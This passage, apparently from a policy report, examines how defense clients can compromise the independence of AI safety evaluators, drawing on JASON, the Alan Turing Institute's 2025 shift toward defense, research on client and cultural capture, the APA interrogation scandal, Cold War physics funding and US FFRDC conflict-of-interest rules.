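JASON, a group of academic scientists who have advised the US government on defense since 1960, lost its sponsors twice and survived. Its members keep their university jobs and spend part of the summer on studies, many of them secret. They choose new members themselves.

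That last rule caused a dispute with DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency and JASON's main sponsor. DARPA wanted JASON to admit people the agency had picked. JASON refused, and in 2002 DARPA ended its sponsorship. Another Pentagon research office soon took over. In 2019 the Pentagon declined to renew JASON's contract, and the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration, took over.

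An important reason DARPA failed to change JASON's membership rule is that the members had other jobs, such as professorships, and could afford to lose a summer's fees. JASON was also cheap by Pentagon standards, which made it easier for another office to take over its funding. Letting DARPA choose the members would also have made JASON less useful to other agencies, which would have had less reason to trust its advice.

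In the 2019 dispute, however, the Pentagon's contract lapsed, and other agencies that had been buying studies through it lost their usual way of hiring the group. Even with eight clients, an evaluator depends on one of them if that client can end the agreement through which all eight pay.

JASON's new sponsors were also part of the national security establishment. They could keep it funded after a quarrel with one office, but probably not after a finding that all of them disliked. Most AI safety organizations can't copy this arrangement anyway. A few dozen professors can write a good report in a summer, but testing new AI models all year takes full-time engineers and expensive computing.

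### The Alan Turing Institute

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, is closer to an AI safety organization, although safety is only part of its work. The government set it up in 2015 and it added AI to its work two years later, according to the BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence*. It has worked mainly on health, the environment and national security, and has become more interested in the responsible use of AI.

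The Alan Turing Institute is an independent charity, but it relies on public money. Its *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025) reports income of £49.0 million for the year to March 2025. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public funding body, provided £20.3 million (41 percent). Another £14.4 million (29 percent) came through a subsidiary that handles income from the institute's defense and security partners, which include the Ministry of Defence and two intelligence agencies, GCHQ and MI5. Defense clients were therefore already important to the institute before it was told to prioritize them.

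EPSRC had awarded the institute £100 million over five years to cover core costs, starting at £18 million a year and rising to £22 million. The institute had £11.1 million in free reserves. If it had lost the £19 million due in 2025–26 and its budget had otherwise balanced, those reserves would have lasted about seven months, about as long as those of the invented evaluator with the large contract. But the institute had just run a deficit of £9.2 million, which it covered from its reserves.

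#### The minister's letter

In July 2025 Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, wrote to Douglas Gurr, the chair of the Alan Turing Institute. He wanted the institute to prioritize defense, national security and "sovereign capabilities", meaning AI that Britain controls itself. He also suggested new leadership. According to the BBC, Kyle said the institute should continue to receive the funding it needed for reform, but he made further investment depend on results and said its long-term funding could be reviewed the following year.

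Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention* reported that work on other subjects would have to be "reoriented to support this renewed focus". Civil Society's *Commission assesses restructure concerns at Alan Turing Institute* (2025) reported that Kyle also wanted the reforms to lead to "reduced dependency" on government money from 2026–27. He was asking the institute to follow the government's priorities more closely, but it would have less reason to do so if it relied less on government money.

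Kyle may not have been able to carry out a threat to the grant. In an opinion article in UnHerd (2025), Alex Chalmers pointed out that ministers did not choose the institute's chief executive or chair and had no say in its governance. EPSRC controlled the main grant, and the law restricted ministers from interfering in its funding decisions. Chalmers thought the institute's leaders were trying to play the government and EPSRC off against each other, and expected the leaders to resist.

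Gurr and the chief executive, Jean Innes, gave way within days, at least in public. On August 15 they agreed to "step up" defense work and strengthen ties with the defense community, including at board level. They said health and environmental work would continue where it supported the government's aims and private funders' interests, according to Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025). Gurr told staff that defense should not be the "sole focus", but also that the institute had set up a senior working group with government officials, the BBC's *UK's Turing AI Institute responds to staff anger about defence focus* reported.

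#### The staff complaint and the resignation

Some employees had meanwhile sent an anonymous complaint to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales. They warned that the institute could collapse if it lost the £100 million grant, according to the BBC's *Staff fear UK's Turing AI Institute at risk of collapse*. But they were angriest at their own leaders, whom they accused of misusing public funds, failing to deliver on the charity's mission and creating a culture of fear. The institute said that an independent investigation of an earlier complaint had found no concerns.

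The staff and the minister both wanted new leaders, so the dispute was not between a principled staff and an overbearing minister. In late 2024, before Kyle wrote his letter, 93 employees signed a statement of no confidence in the leadership.

This makes Innes's resignation, announced on September 4, 2025, hard to interpret. She said her work on the new strategy was ending and it was the right time for someone else to take over. Kyle's letter may have hastened her departure, but job cuts and canceled projects had already put her under pressure for months. Civil Society's *Alan Turing Institute CEO resigns amid government pressure* (2025) reported that the Charity Commission had by then opened a compliance case. The commission later gave the trustees advice.

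Charity trustees have to pursue their charity's purposes, even when a large funder wants something else. If the purpose is narrow, such as treating heart disease, that duty gives them a strong reason to refuse a minister's request. The institute's legal purpose is public education in data science, mainly through research. Defense research fits easily within that purpose, so the duty gave the trustees little basis for refusing it.

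#### The government's case

Kyle had reasons to want change. Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute governance ‘not fit for purpose’* (2024) reported that an independent review that year found the institute was doing valuable work but that its governance was a "hindrance". Chalmers argued that the institute had been slow to recognize the importance of large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, and had got lost in political arguments about ethics. He said people working in AI respected its defense team more than the rest of the institute. The institute's leaders agreed with part of this criticism, writing in the annual report that the lesson of its first ten years was to do fewer things on a larger scale.

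The government also made a more general argument. A spokesperson for Kyle's department said it was fair for the government to have "some kind of input" because the institute relied so heavily on public funding, according to Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* (2025). This argument is hard to dismiss, because elected ministers answer for how public money is spent and researchers have no right to an unconditional grant.

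But poor performance, though a reason to improve an institute, doesn't settle what it should study. Timothy Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, had no objection to some defense work but accused the government of using it as cover for a wider institutional failure. He wanted the institute to give disinterested advice on the ethics and regulation of AI. The institute had successes outside defense, too. Its researchers helped build Aardvark, a weather forecasting system that runs on a desktop computer and, by the institute's account, is as accurate worldwide as the main American forecasting system.

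#### What changed

The largest cuts came before Kyle's letter. In April 2025, three months earlier, the chief scientist said that only 22 of 104 projects would go forward. The annual report attributes the closure, completion or transfer of 78 projects to a strategy that followed an independent review in 2023 and conditions set by EPSRC, although Computer Weekly linked their loss to the letter. EPSRC's money influenced these decisions, but they are not evidence of pressure to do military work.

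After the letter, the institute began a program to protect power, water and transport systems from cyberattacks. It also asked a retired air force officer, Blythe Crawford, to advise on how it could support the government's defense ambitions. Health and environmental research continued, at least at first. In October, *Turing Institute launches new science and innovation programme* (Claridge, 2025) listed both alongside defense.

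Outside support probably helped these subjects. The Met Office, the national weather service, was a partner in the forecasting work, and the drug company Roche was a partner in health research. Research on AI's effects on society and public policy fared worse. The leaders of a program that helped the public sector use AI quit in July. At a staff meeting in September, managers reportedly said that health and environmental work might continue on non-government money but that ministers were not interested in digital society and policy. The annual report describes that area as a "developing" function that will respond to demand. The pattern may have other explanations, including the quality of the work, but it is worrying for AI safety because research on a technology's risks often has no natural buyer.

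Kyle's policy continued after he left the department in a reshuffle in early September 2025. Later that month, another minister, Patrick Vallance, told the House of Lords that the institute still had to move further away from a broad portfolio, according to Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025). In April 2026, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that includes EPSRC, published an independent midterm review. The reviewers praised the institute's science but found its value for money and its fit with national strategy "not yet satisfactory". They recommended a single mission with "national resilience, security and defence at its core", according to UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*.

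This mattered more than Kyle's letter because UKRI, unlike Kyle, had power over the money. UKRI promised to work with the incoming chief executive on a plan by September 2026, which independent assessors would examine. It also said it was prepared to make "difficult changes" in the national interest. The legal barrier between ministers and research funding may have slowed the government down, but it offered no protection once the funder's own reviewers reached a similar conclusion, which they may have done on the merits. The reviewers also recommended bringing back outside scientific advice and scrutiny, which could help the institute resist bad demands from anyone.

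The institute's case was a change of mission and falls outside the definition of mission drift, because the minister made his request openly and the chair and chief executive openly accepted it. But they accepted while the institute's main source of income was in doubt. A definition based only on whether the governing body publicly chose the change will miss this kind of pressure. The test should also include whether the board could have refused and kept the institute open.

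By October 2026 the Alan Turing Institute was advertising for a senior scientist to work on "sovereign" language models (*Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling*). The post was in its fundamental research department, so the government's priorities had reached beyond the defense program. The following month, Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026) reported that a midterm review had found "positive progress" in the value the institute offered taxpayers. That is good for the institute's finances, but value for money is the funder's measure of success, and an institute could score well on it without ever telling the government anything unwelcome.

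## Adopting the client's judgment without being told to

An evaluator with years of money in reserve could still come to read test results the way its defense client does, just from working alongside the client. Nobody would need to threaten its funding, and its staff wouldn't feel they had given in. They would probably say they now understood the problem better, which would sometimes be true.

### What client capture means

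Client capture occurs when clients are so powerful that the professionals they hire lose their independence. An accountant is captured, for example, if the company that hired them can decide what counts as profit. The idea comes from research on lawyers, accountants and other professionals, and the sociologists Kevin Leicht and Mary Fennell were early users of the term.

Gunz, Gunz and Dinovitzer (2014), in *Unpacking client capture*, looked for the problem in corporate law firms. They start from the risk that clients who influence their advisers will get bad advice. This can happen because a company's lawyers deal with its managers, who may want approval for something that would hurt the company. An evaluator working for a defense ministry is in a similar position. It deals mostly with the office buying the system, whose staff would like it to pass. The soldiers who will use the system,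 and who would rather hear about its faults, don't attend the meetings.

*Previous and Prospective Career Mobility* needs a yardstick for compromised judgment, and patent law supplies one.

Lawyers who apply for a US patent must tell the patent office about any relevant earlier invention they know of, even if doing so hurts the client's application. *Previous and Prospective Career Mobility, Client Capture, and Compromised Professional Judgment* uses this duty to examine whether lawyers withhold what they know for clients they depend on heavily. AI evaluators rarely have such a clear duty, and outsiders can seldom find out what an evaluator knew when it wrote a report.

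Professionals may adopt a client's judgment without noticing. Steven Vaughan, who researched large London law firms, said in a talk that he had found "pockets of client capture here and there" and that some of the lawyers involved didn't realize it (Legal Futures, *City lawyers "privately regulated by clients"*).

### Identity, status and relationships

The most detailed account of how this could happen concerns bank regulators. In the two decades before the financial crisis of 2007–2009, American regulators repeatedly gave banks what they wanted. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, doubts that self-interest fully explains this. Many regulators seem to have sincerely believed that freer financial markets were good for the public. Other people disputed the banks' arguments at the time, and Kwak suggests that regulators found those arguments so convincing partly because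 of whom they identified with, looked up to and spent time with.

People tend to trust members of their own group, even when they were assigned to it at random. In one experiment that Kwak describes, trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted members of their own randomly assigned platoon more than members of other platoons. Bank regulators often worked inside the banks they supervised, and many later took jobs in finance. In 2010, a new consumer protection agency sent a team to visit a bank. An executive mistook one of the bank's regular government supervisors for a member of the team, and the supervisor replied, "No, I'm one of you."

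People also defer to those with high status, sometimes for poor reasons. In another experiment, players offered more money to people labeled "star" after a trivia quiz, although the researchers had in effect assigned the labels at random. Bankers had wealth, glamour and the support of Nobel Prize-winning economists, while military officers get their status from having risked their lives or from knowing secrets. An evaluator who has never been near a battlefield may find it hard to tell generals that they accept too much risk. Some of that deference is reasonable, since generals know more about battlefields, but it can easily extend to questions about software.

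Personal relationships make it harder to disappoint someone. Supermarket cashiers worked faster when productive colleagues could watch them from behind, but only if they often shared shifts with those colleagues. Regulators tend to meet most often with people from industry. In early 2011 the head of the agency that oversees derivatives estimated that over 90 percent of 475 recent meetings were with large institutions and corporations. In defense work the imbalance could be greater, because the foreign civilians whom a targeting error might kill have no representatives at the ministry.

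This evidence is suggestive at best. Being generous to a "star" in a game is very different from misjudging a weapon, and most of the experiments involved strangers and small sums. The same pressures can also work against a client. Kwak contrasts bank regulators with staff at the Environmental Protection Agency, who often join to protect the environment and expect their colleagues to do the same. People who join an AI safety organization may have similar expectations, at least until the organization starts hiring mainly for military experience.

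### What would prove it

Anyone who dislikes an organization's conclusions can call it captured. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that scholars and journalists call regulators captured far too readily, often just because an industry benefited from a rule. They give the example of a much-quoted 1892 letter in which the corporate lawyer Richard Olney assured a railroad president that the new federal railroad commission would increasingly take the "railroad view of things". The letter is good evidence of what Olney expected, but it doesn't show what the commission did.

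Carpenter and Moss count regulation as captured only if the industry intentionally and repeatedly diverts it from the public interest to serve its own. Someone who alleges capture should therefore:

- say what the public interest required, in terms that others could show to be wrong;
- show that policy moved away from this and toward what the industry wanted;
- show that the industry deliberately acted to bring about the move, and did so effectively enough to explain a good part of it.

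Carpenter and Moss apply the same standard to the kind of influence Kwak describes, so showing a motive or a benefit is not enough. Kwak thinks that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that this influence decided the outcome, because people always have several reasons for their beliefs. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), he also concedes that it would be hard to find data on, say, how many regulators' children go to school with lobbyists' children. But he argues that if we ignore such influences, we will protect regulators from bribery and little else.

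The requirement of intent doesn't fit client capture very well. A ministry could change how its evaluator thinks without trying to, just by being friendly and well informed. Proof of intent matters if we want to blame the ministry, but to decide whether we can rely on the evaluator, it should be enough to show that the relationship caused the change. The other requirements apply to evaluators unchanged, and merely agreeing with the client doesn't meet them.

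Suppose the evaluator of the invented language model, which made serious errors in 40 of 1,000 summaries, said at the outset that an error rate above 2 percent was too high for commanders to rely on, but two years later calls 4 percent acceptable because staff officers make mistakes too. This looks like capture, though the new standard might be better than the old one if the evaluator had meanwhile tested the officers and found that they made serious errors 6 percent of the time. Capture is more likely if it just took the ministry's word about the officers, and more likely still if it kept the 2 percent limit for hospitals that used the same model for equally serious decisions and had equally fallible staff.

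### Experiments on hired experts

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by assigning experts to a side themselves. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files. They led some of the experts to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defense. The experts scored each offender on two standard tests of how dangerous a person is likely to be.

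Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defense, even though both groups read the same files. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a typical expert on the prosecution's side scored that file higher than about 80 percent of those on the defense's side did. The bias was larger on the test that left more to the expert's judgment. Murrie and colleagues concluded that the effect occurred among some of the experts, so we shouldn't assume that everyone is equally susceptible.

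The deception was necessary because lawyers look for experts who are likely to agree with them. The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* explains that in a real trial, researchers can't easily separate the effect of being hired from the lawyers' choice of expert. Defense ministries choose their evaluators too, so a ministry that never pressured anyone could still end up with agreeable evaluators by renewing the contracts of those it found sensible.

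Murrie and Boccaccini later sent the experts their scores so they could see how they compared with others. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that the experts still didn't see themselves as biased. This is a problem for any organization whose main protection is asking its staff whether they feel independent.

Hired experts may come to believe the judgments that favor their clients, rather than knowingly shading what they say in public. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, compared people's public statements with their private judgments. Affiliation with an interested party influenced both, even when people had a clear incentive to be objective in private. The researchers inferred that the participants believed their own biased assessments. In an experiment that Bazerman, Moore and George Loewenstein described in the Harvard Business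 Review in 2002, people played auditors for the buyer or the seller of a fictional company, then privately estimated its true value, with a reward for accuracy. The seller's auditors gave estimates that were on average 30 percent higher than the buyer's auditors did, although both had read the same information.

In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue that conflicts of interest compromise professionals gradually, and often without their knowledge. They call this "moral seduction". If they are right, rewarding accuracy and threatening punishment will help less than we might hope, because people who think they are being accurate have no reason to change.

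We can only infer how much of this applies to AI evaluators. The closest match is work in which people judge whether a model's answers are dangerous or decide how to describe mixed results. An automatic test that counts how often a program crashes leaves much less room for bias, although someone still has to choose the test and decide how many crashes are too many. Evaluators may also work in teams whose members check each other, which should reduce bias if they don't all share the same loyalty.

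A bigger difference is that the forensic experts knew which answer would help their side, while a ministry could sincerely want to know whether a system works. An evaluator that identified with such a client might become more careful. The experiments are more worrying when an evaluator's contacts at the ministry have already promised their superiors that the system will be ready by spring. Researchers could test this directly by giving two groups of evaluators the same model outputs and telling one group that the ministry's purchasing office had hired them and the other that the safety inspectors had. An organization could run this test on its own staff if they agreed beforehand to occasional deception.

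### The American Psychological Association

Psychologists helped the US military and the CIA interrogate prisoners after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Some advised interrogators at Guantánamo Bay on how to question detainees. By 2005, press reports had linked health professionals to abusive interrogations, and the American Psychological Association (APA), the main US professional body for psychologists, had to decide whether its members could ethically help with interrogations.

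The APA set up a task force on psychological ethics and national security, known as PENS. Six of its nine voting members worked for the military or intelligence agencies or had close ties to them, and some had direct experience with interrogations. The APA could reasonably want members who knew the job, but these members were also judging work that they or their colleagues did. A senior APA official who attended the meeting was married to an Army psychologist who had advised interrogators at Guantánamo.

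The task force met for a single weekend in June 2005 and concluded that psychologists could ethically advise on national security interrogations. Its report forbade them to take part in torture or cruel treatment, but it relied heavily on US law to define those terms, when government lawyers had interpreted that law very permissively. It didn't list specific techniques to avoid. The APA's board adopted the report within days, without waiting for the association's larger governing council to vote. Of the three civilian voting members, one later resigned from the task force and another publicly criticized how it had worked.

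Other professions reached a different conclusion. In 2006 both the American Psychiatric Association and the American Medical Association told doctors not to take part directly in interrogations. This is one of the better comparisons because the doctors faced the same war and the same government, though it's imperfect because doctors have a longer tradition of refusing to do harm and psychologists do many jobs that don't involve treating patients.

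In 2008 the APA's members voted, by 59 percent, against working at sites that violated international law unless they worked for the detainees or for an independent human rights group, but the policy dispute continued. In late 2014, after the journalist James Risen accused the association of cooperating with the government on interrogation, its board hired David Hoffman, a former federal prosecutor, to investigate.

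Hoffman, Carter and colleagues (2015), in *Independent Review Report to APA*, accused American Psychological Association (APA) officials of "collusion" with the Defense Department. They found that the association's ethics director and others had coordinated with Pentagon officials to produce loose guidelines that restricted the military no more than its own rules did. In later years, they wrote, the two sides worked in a "secret joint venture" against attempts within the association to tighten the policy. They didn't find that APA officials knew about the abuses as they happened, but concluded that they had good reason to be suspicious and avoided finding out.

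No one seems to have threatened the APA. Hoffman and colleagues thought its officials mainly wanted to please the Pentagon, which employed many psychologists, and to protect the association's public image. So material interest was involved, not just unconscious absorption of a client's views, although the interest was that of a whole profession in good relations with a large employer. The Pentagon was a client mostly in a loose sense, because the APA wasn't selling it a service, as an AI evaluator would.

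The APA soon apologized, and several senior officials left. In August 2015 its council voted 157 to 1 to bar psychologists from national security interrogations. The Coalition for Ethical Psychology, which had opposed the association's policy for years, lists the ban among the key events in its campaign in *Two Steps the American Psychological Association Should Take Today*. The Pentagon then sharply reduced the role of psychologists at Guantánamo. The association had evidently had considerable power over its members' work there, because the military preferred not to put psychologists in breach of their professional rules.

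The people the report accused rejected its account. They argued that the Pentagon had already forbidden abusive interrogations by 2005, so guidelines that matched its rules were not loose, and that Hoffman had treated ordinary consultation between an association and its military members as a conspiracy. Several of them sued Hoffman, his law firm and the APA for defamation in 2017. The APA's division for military psychologists had set up a task force to respond to the report, and the task force's work appears on the Society for Military Psychology's *Hoffman Report* page. Hoffman's firm revised the report in September 2015, but the dispute over its main conclusions continued.

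The objection about Pentagon policy is the more serious one. If the military's rules were already strict, then coordination with the military didn't move the APA away from the public interest, and Carpenter and Moss's standard isn't met. But a rule against abuse depends on how abuse is defined, and the APA could have set a clearer standard of its own. The objection about ordinary consultation is harder to accept for contacts that APA officials hid from their own members. The lesson of the experiments may also apply to Hoffman, whom the APA had hired. By 2015 its board may have wanted a harsh report that would let it make a clean break. That possibility is a reason to read the replies of the people he accused, though it isn't evidence that he was wrong.

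Critics had suspected most of this since 2005 because they could see who was on the task force, but they had no evidence of what the officials had said to each other. Hoffman's team got that evidence from internal emails ten years later, with the association's consent.

### Did military money change physics?

It is hard to assess one association's judgment and much harder to assess a whole field's. Historians have argued for decades about whether the Pentagon changed the course of American physics.

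In a lecture at MIT, Kaiser (2020) summarized figures collected by the historian Paul Forman. US funding for basic physics research, meaning research with no specific product in mind, grew 25-fold over about 15 years, starting just before the Second World War. In 1949, 96 percent of the money came from defense-related agencies, including the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian body responsible for nuclear weapons. Congress set up the National Science Foundation in 1950 to provide civilian funding, but by 1954 the defense share had risen to 98 percent.

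In 1987 Forman argued that military money had changed what physicists studied as well as how much research they did. They turned toward techniques and devices the military could use, such as the electronics that led to the laser. Many of them thought they were using the money to follow their own curiosity, but Forman thought the military was getting what it wanted from them.

In *Cold war and hot physics*, Kevles agrees that defense agencies were the main patrons of American civilian science between 1945 and 1957, but describes physics as flourishing and becoming more diverse. It grew in areas close to military needs, such as microelectronics, and also in high-energy particle physics, which is much harder to turn into a weapon. In the 1990 version of his argument, Kevles replied to Forman that the money could not have diverted physicists from a purer physics, because none existed. He argued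 that physics is whatever physicists do, and that their choices have always depended partly on who pays.

Kevles is right that Forman needs something to compare Cold War physics with. Prewar physics won't work, because the discoveries of the 1930s and 1940s would have changed physics no matter who funded it. But we can still think that a different funder would have funded a different mix of topics, even if we don't believe in pure physics. A health ministry with the Pentagon's budget would presumably have paid for more medical physics and less radar.

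Later research partly supports each side. *Device Physics vis-à-vis Fundamental Physics in Cold War America* (Bromberg, 2006) examined the papers of physicists in the fields that Forman's supporters usually cite. The same people who built military devices also worked on fundamental questions, which suggests that device work didn't simply crowd out other research. The history of oceanography seems to fit Forman's account better. According to Watkins and Ohnesorge's review of the same title, Naomi Oreskes's *Science on a Mission* (2021) found that US Navy money affected the field's content through its priorities and practices.

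A funder's influence on topics is easier to find than its influence on answers. Heyck and Kaiser (2010), in *New Perspectives on Science and the Cold War*, point to a military-funded project whose researchers interviewed refugees from the Soviet Union and concluded that the Soviet system was more stable and more popular than American leaders wanted to believe. So a military patron can choose the question and still get an answer it dislikes. An AI safety organization might likewise report honestly on every system it tests while its client decides which systems it tests.

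Scientists may also have agreed with the military because nearly everyone did. Wolfe argues in *Defending Cold War Science* that "following the money" can't explain why officials and much of the public thought science would help win the Cold War. A physicist who worked on radar in 1951 may have wanted to do so before any officer asked. Forman's figures can't distinguish that physicist from one who was persuaded by the funding.

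### The missing comparison in AI safety

Researchers can't observe the counterfactual, or what would have happened without the money, so they look for a similar group that didn't get it. American physics in 1954 offered almost no such group, because 98 percent of its funding came from defense-related agencies. Funding cuts provide a little evidence. Good Science Project's *Moonshots, the Impact of Science Cuts, the Genesis Mission, and more* describes research on past cuts to American defense research, after which output in the fields the Pentagon had traditionally supported fell relative to other countries. This shows that the money increased the amount of research, but not what those scientists would have studied if someone else had paid them all along.

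Mission drift is easier to detect in an AI safety organization than in physics, because the organization has a stated purpose. Kevles could say that physics is whatever physicists do, but an organization that promised to reduce accidents can't say that AI safety is whatever its staff do. We can therefore often show a gap between its purpose and its work. Showing that a defense client caused the gap is much harder, and we need to know the cause to choose a remedy.

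Suppose an evaluator spent half its time on accident risks before it took on a defense client, and three years later it spends 30 percent, with most of the difference going to cyberattacks. The client may have caused the shift, but AI models may also have become much better at hacking, or donors may have lost interest in accidents. If similar evaluators without defense clients went from 50 percent to 40 percent over the same period, a simple estimate is that half of the 20-point fall came from whatever affected everyone and the other half from the client.

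That estimate could be too high or too low. The ministry may have picked this evaluator because the evaluator was already turning to cyberattacks, in which case the ministry may have caused none of the fall. Or the ministry may have influenced the other evaluators too. Evaluators hire from each other, attend the same conferences and copy each other's tests, so a group that has never met a defense official could still pick up a defense ministry's idea of which dangers matter. The comparison would then understate the ministry's influence, perhaps badly.

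Better records would help show whether an evaluator has adopted its client's judgment. Before signing a defense contract, the evaluator could write down its research plans and its standards for an acceptable result. It could also keep the proposals it turned down and note why. A reviewer could then see whether it rejected accident research because the proposals were weak or because nobody had time for them. These records are easy to make at the start but almost impossible to reconstruct ten years later, when the people involved may sincerely believe they always agreed with the client.

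## How US defense research centers protect their independence, and from whom

Good records can show that a client has changed an organization's judgment, but only afterward. The United States has tried to prevent such changes by restricting what some of its defense advisers may sell and whom they may work for. Its rules for federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) grew partly out of disputes in the 1940s and 1950s. An AI safety organization that wanted to work for the Pentagon could copy many of these rules.

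The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026) explains that the centers do research that neither the government nor private companies could do as well alone. The Pentagon sponsored ten in 2019, according to *DOD's Use of Study and Analysis Centers* (2019) by GAO, Congress's audit agency. Five mainly wrote studies to guide policy. RAND ran three of those five, and the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) ran one.

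### The bargain

The Pentagon's research centers don't earn profits for owners, manufacture products, work for commercial clients or compete with companies for federal contracts. In return, the Pentagon can hire them without competitive bidding and keep them for decades. It also gives them access to secret plans and companies' confidential data.

Companies tolerate this access because of the restrictions. An aircraft maker might show its cost records to an IDA analyst, but it would be foolish to show them to a competitor's employee. The access also makes a center hard to replace. In 2016 the Army gave RAND's Arroyo Center a study of how long-term budget trends would affect its forces. GAO reports that the work required knowledge of defense planning scenarios, which would have given an industrial contractor an advantage over its competitors.

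Many AI safety organizations would have to give up part of their business to accept these terms. Faculty, for instance, works for AI developers and sells software to armed forces. But the terms would suit some kinds of AI testing well. If the Pentagon wanted to compare unreleased models from four developers, each developer would have to show the evaluator things it hides from the other three. They would probably be more willing to do that if the evaluator could never work for any of them.

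A rule against commercial clients protects an evaluator's independence from industry, but it also makes the evaluator more dependent on its sponsor, because it has fewer other clients to turn to if it disagrees with the Pentagon.

There are some ways around the limits on what a defense research center can do. A sponsor may pay a fee on top of the center's costs, and the Office of Technology Assessment noted in 1995 that these fees allowed a small amount of independent research. The ban on competing for federal contracts doesn't apply to the organization that runs a defense center, so RAND can run its AI center, with donors' support, alongside its work for the Pentagon.

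### The agreement, the review and the ceiling

Each center has a written agreement with its sponsor, who can renew it after a term of up to five years. The agreement defines the center's purpose, states whether the center may work for anyone else, and must cover how the center will use and dispose of its reserves. An evaluator needs reserves to survive the loss of a client, but under these agreements the client has a say in what happens to them.

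Most of these terms come from the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the US government's rulebook for buying goods and services. In 2025 the Trump administration began cutting the rulebook down to provisions that are required by statute or needed for sound purchasing. The new text on research centers, published by the FAR Council as *FAR Overhaul*, keeps the main terms. Centers must still operate "in the public interest with objectivity and independence," be free of organizational conflicts of interest, and disclose their affairs to the sponsor. Organizational conflicts of interest are other interests or relationships that might keep a center from giving impartial advice or give it an unfair advantage.

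The Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 35* (2026) requires Pentagon contracting officers to use the new text starting February 1, 2026. The requirement lasts until officials withdraw it or write the changes into the permanent regulations. The ban on commercial work comes from a separate Pentagon instruction.

Before renewing an agreement, the sponsor must review whether it still needs the center, whether someone else could do the work, and how well the center has maintained its objectivity and independence. So the client judges whether the center is independent, and the head of the client agency decides whether to keep it. If the agency wants to end its sponsorship, it must tell other agencies that use the center and let them take over the sponsorship. This could help a center whose sponsor has turned against it, much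 as finding new sponsors helped JASON.

The same review covers how quickly the center responds and how well it knows the sponsor's needs. Both are reasonable goals, but they conflict with independence. The Air Force put RAND in California so that officials in Washington wouldn't interrupt its research with daily requests. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the 1990 acquisition rules may have been the first to make quick response an official part of a center's job. An analyst who answers urgent questions all week will learn a lot about the client's problems, but may have little time to consider whether those are the right questions.

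Congress also limits how much work the Pentagon can give its centers each year, measured in staff years of 1,810 hours of paid technical work. The limit was 5,750 staff years from 2013 to 2017, not counting intelligence programs, and Congress raised it to 6,030 in 2018. The five study centers could use up to 1,125 of these in each of those years. GAO traces the limit to concerns in the 1990s that the Pentagon was using the centers inefficiently.

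The ceiling on staff years may give the centers a little protection from individual clients. Pentagon officials said demand for the centers' work far exceeded the limit, so if one office dropped a study, another would probably want the staff. But top officials divide the staff years among the centers, and the main sponsor approves each project. A center therefore risks less by annoying a program manager than by annoying the people who control its allocation.

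Even program managers have some power over the money. The Office of Technology Assessment found that less than a tenth of the Pentagon's funding for its centers had its own line in the budget. Most of the funding came from the programs the centers worked on. Under the same arrangement, the budget for developing a military AI model could also pay for the study of whether it was safe. A separate appropriation for testing would remove that problem, though the Pentagon would still be the client.

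### Screening for conflicts

Centers also check their staff for personal conflicts of interest. IDA and RAND use automated systems to screen people when they are hired and again when they start a project. IDA checks whether staff or members of their households have ties to companies in the field the staff will study. It may grant a waiver if someone's financial interest in a single company is below $15,000.

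GAO gives examples of how the centers handle employees' conflicts of interest. One RAND employee inherited stock during a project and sold it to avoid a conflict. RAND took another employee off a project because the employee's spouse worked commercially in the area it covered. The Center for Naval Analyses moved an employee to a different project because the employee's spouse worked for the Navy.

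The Navy case is unusual because it involved a tie to the client. In principle, a center could apply the same idea more widely by asking whether an analyst hoped to work for the sponsor or had recently left the office whose program they were assessing. But these checks can't remove the center's own financial tie to the sponsor. A staff member may have to sell $20,000 of stock in a missile company even though the center's whole staff depends on money from the department that wants to buy the missile.

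Pentagon officials told GAO that a sponsor's control over a center's business affairs can limit the risk of organizational conflicts of interest. That is true of the risk that a center will favor a contractor, but more Pentagon control increases the risk that it will favor the Pentagon.

### Douglas Aircraft and the missile program

The rules focus on industry because early disputes were about contractors with an unfair advantage. RAND itself began as a project inside a contractor, the Douglas Aircraft Company. On October 1, 1945, leaders of the Air Force, then part of the Army, discussed how to keep some of their wartime scientists. They didn't think a university would want a highly secret project, and civil service pay was too low to attract the people they needed. In March 1946 they gave Douglas a $10 million contract for research on intercontinental warfare. It probably helped that a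 son of their commander, Henry "Hap" Arnold, had married the daughter of the company's president.

Other aircraft companies were suspicious of Project RAND because it was supposed to advise the Air Force on what weapons it needed, yet it belonged to Douglas, which wanted to sell them. Douglas's managers were also unhappy with the arrangement, because they thought the government was denying the company contracts to avoid appearing to favor it.

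RAND became an independent nonprofit in 1948, with initial funding from the Ford Foundation, and took over the Air Force contract that November, when it had about 300 employees. The separation solved the problem that both Douglas and its competitors had complained about, but left RAND just as dependent on the Air Force, which remained its main client.

A similar dispute arose over missiles in the 1950s. The Air Force hired Ramo-Wooldridge, a California engineering company, to supervise the technical work on its long-range nuclear missiles. It reviewed other contractors' designs and so learned many of their secrets. The Air Force barred it from making hardware for the program, but competitors still worried that it would use what it learned to win later contracts. Their objections became harder to answer in 1958, when Ramo-Wooldridge merged with Thompson Products, a manufacturer, and a subsidiary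 continued the missile work.

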